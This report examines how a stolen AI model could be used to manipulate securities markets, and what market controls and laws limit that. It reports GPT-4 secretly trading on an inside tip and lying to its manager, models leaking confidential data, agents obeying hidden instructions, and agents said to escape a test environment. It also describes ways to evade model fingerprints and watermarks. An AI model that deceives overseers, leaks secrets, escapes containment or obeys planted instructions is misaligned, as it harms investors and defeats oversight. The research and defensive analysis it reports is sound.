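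In those other markets, the programs become cautious by mistake. A bold order may do well on average, but its results vary widely. A program that loses on one through bad luck may stop placing bold orders and never learn that the loss was bad luck. Good luck doesn't offset this, because the program keeps placing the order until the luck averages out. Bold orders therefore tend to disappear. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

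Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less informative, but they respond differently to random trading. Less random trading makes punishment easier and mistakes rarer, so a regulator who managed to reduce it could strengthen collusion that relies on punishment while weakening collusion that arises from mistakes.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" This is a fair legal point and may well decide a court case, but people who get $2 a share less are worse off whether or not there was an agreement.

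The simulated programs were also unrealistically alike, all using the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this similarity helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They accept that a better algorithm could break up the collusion that depends on mistakes, but they doubt anyone would introduce one, because competitors would respond with better algorithms of their own until hardly anybody made a profit. This argument isn't very convincing, because the first trader to upgrade would gain in the meantime, as the cheat does in the table.

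Tran and Yu tested whether colluding trading programs punish a rival that deviates. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. The Q-learning traders had moved 86 per cent of the way from competitive trading to a cartel's, yet the rival never reacted, and deviating was profitable. Programs that considered only the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, restrained their trading even more. When there was very little random trading, the rival did react, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

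These results support the explanation based on mistakes, but they don't clearly count against the one based on punishment, because Tran and Yu's market has no investors who ignore information. Without such investors, prices are efficient, and Dou and colleagues' theory predicts that punishment won't work. According to Dou and colleagues, the original study was still under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

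The results on language models are more relevant to a stolen AI model. In Tran and Yu's trading game, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as a competitive trader should and did not punish its rival. In a separate price-setting game, only one of nine language-model agents with no special training punished rivals that cheated. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one, so an agent's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it is colluding.

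The group in the hypothetical would have trouble colluding in any case. Its twelve accounts are effectively one trader, so it would need to collude with rivals that also had valuable information and were large enough to move the price.

### The model that hid a tip

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a language model would trade on inside information. Manabat describes the set-up, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a financial company and could research shares, trade and message staff. The researchers put it under pressure with an email from its manager saying the company needed better results, a failed search for promising trades, and a forecast of a falling market. An employee then told it about something like an unannounced merger and warned that trading on the information was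 not allowed.

GPT-4 sometimes made the trade anyway. In its private reasoning, it usually described the trade as wrong, weighed the risks and found a justification. It then gave its manager a false explanation for the trade, and in some cases it still denied using inside information when asked directly.

The researchers had looked for a situation that would produce this behaviour, and the behaviour was inconsistent even in the situation they found. Manabat knew of no real case in which an AI system's misbehaviour had led to insider trading. GPT-4 is also an old model, and there appears to be no public result for models from 2025 and 2026 on the same test.

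Manabat describes a June 2025 study in which Anthropic put 16 models in invented companies. Many of them sometimes leaked confidential information to a competitor when their goals conflicted with the company's. In a real company, such a leak could become an illegal tip. *DecepEval* (2026) criticises earlier tests, including Scheurer's, for studying particular conditions within single tasks. Its more than 1,500 test cases vary the pressure, incentives, opportunities and conflicts the model faces.

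Deciding whether a model has lied about a tip takes some care. In the grading examples for one such scenario in *When Agents Collude* (2026), a trader who credits "internal analysis and information from Sally" counts as deceptive, because he mentions the source but not that her information was secret.

A thief's agent would be less exposed to this temptation, since it wouldn't work inside a company where colleagues send it tips. The thief would have to get the information some other way, perhaps by hacking. In a 2008 case that Manabat discusses, a hacker read a company's unpublished results and bought securities less than an hour later. A trial court found no insider trading because he owed no duty to anyone involved, but an appeals court revived the SEC's case, holding that Rule 10b-5 does not always require such a duty. The same law would apply to a hacker who gave stolen results to a stolen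 agent.

### When an outsider fools the agent

In 2000, investors sold Emulex shares because they believed a false press release. Wang and Saxena's tests suggest that trading agents are just as easy to fool. Besides the invented headline described earlier, the tests used several hoaxes that had moved real markets, including the Emulex release. The three language models tested sold their whole positions in response.

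False news can also cost an agent money without causing a crash. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which misleading headlines reduced a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The news feed is an easy way to manipulate an agent because anyone can publish to it, and the agent trades on what it reads rather than giving an answer that a person might question.

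An outsider may instead hide instructions to the agent in a web page or document that it reads. Wang and Saxena cite evidence that this still works against recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An outsider could also alter the model itself so that it behaves differently only in certain situations. Anyone who gets a stolen model from a stranger is particularly at risk, because the model's developer won't check the copy for them.

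These attacks make theft less important to the overall danger. Someone who wanted to repeat the Emulex hoax today could publish the false story and leave the selling to agents that other people run lawfully, without needing a trading agent of his own, stolen or otherwise.

### Intent, and who is answerable

An operator who orders an agent to spoof clearly intends it, and is as guilty as if he had placed the orders himself. His liability is less clear if the agent learned to spoof without his knowledge. American futures regulators have said that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd thinks this may mean that an agent's inadvertent spoofing is legal, even though it harms other traders as much as deliberate spoofing does. An operator who later notices the pattern and leaves the agent running would find it much harder to claim that he didn't intend the spoofing.

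Fraud is somewhat easier to prove, because American courts generally accept extreme recklessness as well as intent under Rule 10b-5. An operator who let an agent publish without restriction about companies whose shares it traded might be liable even without planning any particular lie. An operator whose agent only read a false story and traded on it would not be liable, unless the operator had reason to know the story was false.

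The agent can't be fined or imprisoned. If neither the operator nor anyone else had the required state of mind, there may be nobody to convict for a harmful trade. Manabat argues that existing law covers only part of the insider-trading risk from AI systems and recommends that firms adopt specific policies. Regulators have been moving away from special rules. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew proposed rules on brokers' and investment advisers' use of predictive technology.

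Theft simplifies some questions of liability. The developer did not choose to supply the thief, gave him no instructions and could not stop the agent, so it is hard to see how it could have intended the trades. Victims might argue that the developer guarded the weights carelessly, but they would have to show that it owed them a duty to protect the weights, and no court appears to have decided whether developers have such a duty. The thief is the operator, and he can be convicted of stealing the model even if no one can prove manipulation.

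Stealing a model does not prove an intention to manipulate a market. A thief whose agent learned to spoof could argue, as an honest operator could, that he did not intend it to. Prosecutors could reply that he deliberately ran the agent without supervision, which would help them show recklessness, but recklessness would not be enough to prove spoofing.

### What a stolen model adds

Someone who steals a model escapes its developer's monitoring and may be able to remove the model's refusals. But most manipulation doesn't require a leading AI model, which limits the advantage of stealing one. Sarao used modified commercial software. The Emulex hoax took one press release, and insider trading takes a tip and a brokerage account. The programs that colluded in Dou and colleagues' simulation were far simpler than any language model and stored little more than tables of scores.

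A capable model would be most useful for spreading false news. It could write hundreds of posts in the voices of different investors, reply to doubters and adapt the story as the price moved. But open-weight models can probably do this well enough, given that a single crude press release worked on people in 2000 and on three language models in 2026.

Theft of a model could make trading misconduct harder to investigate. When someone rents a model, the developer may have a record of their instructions, which could be the best evidence of their intentions. A stolen model, like an open-weight one, leaves only the records that its operator chooses to keep. Without those records, investigators would have to infer the operator's intentions from the orders themselves and from anything the operator had said to other people.

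## What stands between a stolen system and the market

The group in the hypothetical has to send its orders through a broker, who should know the customer's identity and must check each order before sending it on. The exchange may then pause trading if the price moves too far. The sixth claim is that these controls would not stop a stolen system. None of them is designed to detect stolen software, but they can limit the damage it does.

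### Opening the account

American brokers must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify their identity. A thief who used his own name would pass, because the check doesn't cover the program that will choose the trades.

A thief who wanted to hide could use someone else's details or pay people to open accounts for him. Wang and Saxena cite research that lists deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of a person, among the ways to attack identity checks. He could also break into existing accounts. In 2012 the SEC accused Igors Nagaicevs, a trader in Latvia, of hijacking customers' accounts at American brokers. It said he made more than $850,000 by using them to move the prices of more than 100 securities while he traded the same securities elsewhere. Identity checks would not have prevented this, since the real customers had already passed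 them. Hijacked accounts also contain money, which the group in the hypothetical would otherwise have to supply.

### What the broker checks

The main American control on orders is the SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) explains that the rule also covers brokers whose customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name. A broker therefore can't let a customer trade through its exchange membership and leave all the checks to that customer.

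The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates
- block orders in securities that the customer may not trade
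- restrict access to people and accounts that the broker has approved
- send the broker's surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a thief who trades as its customer can remove every limit from his own scaffold without affecting the broker's. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

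The rule lets brokers set their own limits. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some set limits too high for their type of business, left certain kinds of order out of their checks, or failed to look for possible manipulation afterwards. Others ran separate control systems and never combined each customer's activity across them. FINRA does not say how many brokers had these problems.

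European rules regulate the software more closely. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and introduce it gradually. It must also cap the price, value and number of its orders, and have a kill switch that cancels all its outstanding orders at once. But these duties fall on the firm that runs the algorithm, and generally not on a private customer who connects an agent to an ordinary brokerage account, unless he trades at high frequency. The tests also cover how the algorithm behaves, not who owns it, so a stolen one could pass if it worked properly.

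A kill switch can't undo completed trades. If an agent sells at whatever price is available, it leaves few orders to cancel, so the switch has to block new orders as well. The broker's switch matters most because the thief may not be watching his own. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72 per cent of American banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The survey covered the banks' own models, so it gives little evidence of whether brokers can block a customer's orders.

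When customers bring their own agents, brokers might not examine the software. In a June 2026 letter to the SEC, House Democrats Bill Foster and Brad Sherman (2026) and several colleagues described disclosures in which brokerage platforms say they do not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents. A broker that doesn't audit an agent is unlikely to notice that it runs on a stolen model.

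| Control | What it examines | What it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The customer | A false name |
| US market access rule | Orders and accounts | Orders that are too large or repeated |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Orders, and the software of firms that trade | A faulty algorithm |
| Surveillance after trading | Patterns of orders | Possible manipulation |
| Price bands at the exchange | The share price | A sudden fall |

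### How caps limit a runaway agent

Suppose a fault makes an agent buy 100 shares at $100.02 and sell them again at $100.00, ten times a second. It loses $2 each time, or $1,200 a minute, and would empty a $100,000 account in 83 minutes. If the broker blocks all trading once the account has lost $1,000 in a day, the agent stops after 50 seconds.

It may still be holding 100 shares at that moment, and their price could fall before anyone sells them. The most the account can lose is therefore about

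daily loss limit + shares still held × fall in price before they are sold.

With a $10 fall, that comes to $1,000 + 100 × $10 = $2,000, or 2 per cent of the account. If the same fault hit all twelve accounts, the group would lose $24,000 instead of $1.2 million.

The loss limit mainly protects the agent's operator and the broker. Other investors need a limit on how quickly the agent can sell. Suppose each of the twelve accounts holds 1,000 shares of the small company, and the agent sells them all. In the thinner version of Wang and Saxena's simulated market described earlier, the price falls by about $1 for every eight shares sold per second.

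| Limit on sales | Shares sold per second | Time to sell 12,000 shares | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the agent takes four minutes | 50 | 4 minutes | $6.25 |
| 100 shares a minute for each account | 20 | 10 minutes | $2.50 |
| 100 shares a minute for all twelve together | 1.7 | 2 hours | $0.21 |

A cap of 100 shares on each order would limit the agent much less, because the agent could send ten orders from each account in a second. The cap has to apply to the total over a period of time, which the market access rule allows but does not strictly require.

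The shared limit is by far the most effective, but to apply it, the broker must know that one group controls all twelve accounts. If the accounts are in twelve names at several brokers, perhaps nobody will link them in time. American regulators could use the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders from all brokers, to help link the accounts afterwards.

The rule also doesn't clearly require a broker to block the group's sale. A customer who sells shares he has already paid for borrows nothing, so the sale doesn't use up his credit limit, and an order for 1,000 shares isn't obviously a mistake. FINRA's examples of good practice go further, and include comparing an order with the share's average daily volume, particularly for thinly traded shares, and monitoring the combined effect of a series of smaller orders. A broker that did both would have a good chance of stopping a large sale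 from a single account.

Tight caps would also stop honest investors from selling quickly when they had good reason to. A broker might accept that for a new account trading a small company's shares, but not for a pension fund. When an agent reaches its cap, blocking further trades is safer than selling its shares automatically, since forced sales made the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation much worse.

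### Pauses at the exchange

In response to the 2010 Flash Crash, American exchanges began in 2013 to use Limit Up-Limit Down, a system that stops shares from trading outside a moving price band. The band is centred on the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For shares that cost more than $3, it normally extends 5 per cent above and below that average if the company is large, and 10 per cent if it is smaller. The band is wider for cheaper shares, and it doubles for large companies' shares in the last 25 minutes of the day.

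If a large company's shares have been trading at $100, current rules prevent anyone from selling them below $95. If a huge sell order uses up all the bids down to that price, the unfilled part waits at $95. If buyers don't take the remaining shares within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the company pauses trading for five minutes, and other exchanges must stop too. These rules should prevent trades like the 2010 sale of Accenture shares for a cent each.

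But a pause can come too late. Before trading pauses, the price has to fall by 5 or 10 per cent, to the edge of the band, and stay there for 15 seconds. The twelve accounts in the hypothetical sell within a few seconds, so they would have finished before a pause could start. The pause could still protect people who were about to sell in a panic, but not those who had already sold.

A steady fall in price may not trigger the pause, because the reference price falls too. Suppose a $100 share loses $1 a minute and trades are spread evenly. The average price over the past five minutes is then the price two and a half minutes ago, or $2.50 above the current price. The exchanges update the reference price only when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent, which widens the gap a little, but the share still stays within about 4 per cent of its reference price. It could fall from $100 to $80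 in 20 minutes without reaching a 5 per cent band. The fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation never triggered a pause either.

The bands also apply only from 9:30 am to 4 pm. Companies often publish results after the close, so an agent that trades on news in the evening could sell into a very thin market with no bands. The broker's checks would still apply. Separate American rules halt the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day, but a crash in one small company would not trigger them. EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp price move and lets each exchange set its own thresholds.

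### Markets without a broker

Someone who trades cryptocurrencies can avoid many of these controls. Some offshore crypto exchanges ask for little proof of identity, and the checks in the American market access rule do not apply to trades there. A decentralised exchange is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. It may have no broker or staff to handle orders, and if the exchange is open, anybody with a crypto wallet can trade on it.

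Many decentralised exchanges replace the order book with an automated market maker. This program holds a pool of two assets and sets the price with the formula

tokens in the pool × dollars in the pool = a constant.

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tokens and $1 million, so each token costs $100 and the constant (tokens × dollars) is 10 billion. An agent sells 1,000 tokens to the pool. With 11,000 tokens, the pool must hold 10 billion ÷ 11,000 = $909,091, so the agent receives the other $90,909, or about $91 a token. The price for the next trader is 909,091 ÷ 11,000 = $82.64.

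This sale cut the price by 17 per cent in one step. Unless the exchange's program has a built-in limit, only the agent's own scaffold could have stopped the sale. If the same token costs $100 elsewhere, other traders will probably buy the cheap tokens and bring the price back up. A thief who trades this way harms crypto investors but can't crash the share price of the small company in the hypothetical.

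Company shares have begun to move onto similar systems. On 17 September 2026 the SEC allowed certain venues to use automated market makers to trade tokenised shares (digital tokens that represent ordinary shares). Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking* reports that these venues do not count as exchanges or trading centres under the SEC's main rules on market structure. The usual price bands depend on those rules, so the bands presumably don't bind the new venues directly.

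The SEC's conditions make this gap smaller than the one left by an open decentralised exchange. According to Mondaq's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives*, users need permission to trade, so a venue can turn away people it doesn't know. A venue in the lower tier can handle only 0.25 per cent of a share's average daily volume, and one in the higher tier 2.5 per cent. If a million of a company's shares change hands each day, the lower cap is 2,500 shares. A venue that repeatedly exceeds its cap must stop trading the share for three months.

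The American futures regulator also relaxed its position. Its staff said they would not seek action against companies for failing to register as brokers if the only reason they would need to register is that their software, including crypto wallets, passively lets users trade regulated derivatives. Fewer companies between the customer and the market may therefore have to carry out checks, although the regulated market itself still must.

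### Recognising a stolen model

A developer whose weights have leaked might want to find out who is using them. Watermarks and fingerprints can help it recognise its model. A watermark is a hidden pattern in what the model writes, and a fingerprint is a secret response the model gives to an unusual prompt.

In a common type of watermark, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" halves each time the model chooses one. The developer's software slightly favours green tokens. Ordinary text should contain about half green tokens, so a reader who has the key can test a passage of T tokens with

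z = (green tokens − T ÷ 2) ÷ √(T ÷ 4).

If 140 tokens out of 200 are green, z is 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. The chance of getting at least that many in ordinary text is less than one in 100 million.

A watermark is strong evidence if it is present. But the developer's software usually adds it while the model is running, so a thief who runs the weights with his own software gets output without it. A developer can instead train the model to produce the watermark itself, but further training may weaken it.

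A developer can fingerprint a model by training it to respond to certain secret prompts in ways that no other model is likely to. These fingerprints are stored in the weights, and the developer can still identify a stolen copy after the thief's further training has erased most of them. Suppose the developer creates 1,000 fingerprints and the thief erases 90 per cent. If the developer tries 100 of the prompts on a suspected copy, it can expect about ten correct responses. An unrelated model with a 1 per cent chance of matching each prompt would average one correct response, and its chance of giving at least ten would be less than one in ten million.

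Tests in 2025 suggest that fingerprints survive ordinary changes much better than deliberate attacks. Nasery and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters and found that they persisted after further training on standard data. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), by several of the same researchers, tested attacks that a thief could use to avoid detection. These attacks defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints might therefore help a developer identify a stolen model, but the developer can't rely on them if the thief is trying to avoid detection.

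Distillation makes a stolen system even harder to recognize. A student model can pick up its teacher's watermark from the training text, which might reveal the copying. But Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a copier could remove the watermark by rewording the text before training or by cancelling the watermark as the student generates text.

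Trading creates a more basic problem. A fingerprint test requires querying the model, and a watermark test requires a passage of its writing. The agent in the hypothetical responds only to its own scaffold, and other market participants see only orders such as "sell 500 shares", in which no statistical test can find a text watermark. The developer might be able to identify the model if the group also used it to write false news, sold access to it, or lost control of the server running it.

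### Stopping a stolen model

The developer can't switch off a stolen copy, but if the copy is on one rented server, the server's owner can. Once someone publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run them offline. Meta had some download pages for LLaMA taken down in 2023, but the model stayed in circulation.

An American developer could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop using the model and to hand over or delete the copies. This works against a company such as One R Squared, which has an address and assets to lose, but does much less against an anonymous group abroad. In extraordinary circumstances, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets a judge order the seizure of property without warning its holder. This could recover the only copy of the weights, but the developer would need to know where it was and act before anyone made another.

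Prosecution may punish the thief and deter others, but it is too slow to prevent a crash. Linwei Ding was convicted about two years after he left Google.

Freezing the money may be the most practical remedy. The SEC can ask a court to freeze brokerage accounts when it suspects fraud, and it has sued traders whose names it did not yet know. Trading profits have to sit in an account, at least for a while, which makes them easier to find than a copied file. A freeze would also stop the agent from trading in those accounts, even if nobody identified the model it was using.

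These remedies do little for the investors who sold at the bottom of the crash. American exchanges can cancel trades at obviously mistaken prices, but trades inside the price bands generally stand. The investors would have to sue the group, and could collect only if the group could be found and still had money.

### What authorities proposed in 2026

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed trading by AI agents in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. She thought trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". Her main concern was that agents might respond in the same way to the same trigger and make a market fall worse. Regulators now had to ask whether the financial system could observe and contain what the models did together, as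 well as whether a firm could use its own models well.

Breeden said that designers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives, and that markets could adopt something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. A market-wide switch would apply to stolen agents as well as lawful ones, and would not depend on a thief's cooperation. It would also stop everyone else from trading, so regulators would have to be confident that the danger was worse than a halt.

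Breeden doubted that a person could approve everything an agent did and said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that special AI rules were needed, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden said only that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed", and did not propose a particular rule. In April the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, as Insurance Journal reported.

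Breeden also asked what would happen if the next advance put the latest capabilities in "bad actors' hands". She raised this as a scenario to prepare for, and her discussion of malicious use was about cyber attacks, not stolen trading agents.

In the United States, Foster and Sherman asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions in their letter and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC required caps on funding, positions or order size, and whether a broker's duties changed when a customer used someone else's agent. They also asked what liability AI developers had, and whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on false information or hidden instructions. They did not ask about stolen models. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, though a personal blog is weak evidence that the SEC hadn't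 answered.

In October the director of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers told them not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and said guidance might be "too limited and too late", according to Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft advice on AI in June. Its 12 practices cover matters such as board oversight, risk assessment, data and cyber security. The opening page of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that the FSB's activities are not binding. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) adds that the draft was not meant to address the risks of frontier models. FSB chair Andrew Bailey did raise those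 risks in August in his *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), which also warned of a disorderly fall in markets.

The final advice, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's concern that highly autonomous systems may act "outside intended boundaries".

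Approval triggers are consistent with Breeden's doubts because a person would review only the riskier actions. A firm might let its agent sell 100 shares freely but require approval for 10,000. But the advice is for financial institutions, and the group in the hypothetical isn't one. A thief could remove the trigger from the scaffold as easily as any other limit.

### Are the present rules enough?

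GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, urged the FSB in July to keep its approach based on principles and not tied to any particular technology. Its members would have to pay for any new requirements, but there are good reasons for its position.

The market access rule shows how well this approach can work. The SEC wrote it in 2010, before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account, and it still applies to every order a model sends to an exchange through a broker. The broker doesn't have to decide whether a program counts as AI, and a customer can't avoid the limits by describing the software differently. The laws against fraud and manipulation also cover a person who uses an agent to commit them.

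The argument is weaker when nobody planned the harm. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, points out that securities law often assumes an identifiable person made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. There may be no such person if an agent learns to manipulate prices by itself. Hall's title refers to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company. Limits on one account also can't prevent a crash caused by hundreds of agents that each sell a modest amount. Breeden's market-wide switch is meant to solve that problem.

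The bigger weakness in the defences against a stolen agent trading through a few accounts seems to be how brokers apply existing rules. FINRA found limits that were too high and accounts that nobody added together, and fixing these problems would not require a law about AI. A duty to register or test agents would do little to stop a group that had already committed a serious theft, but a tighter limit on sales of thinly traded shares would restrict the group even if the broker never learned about the theft.
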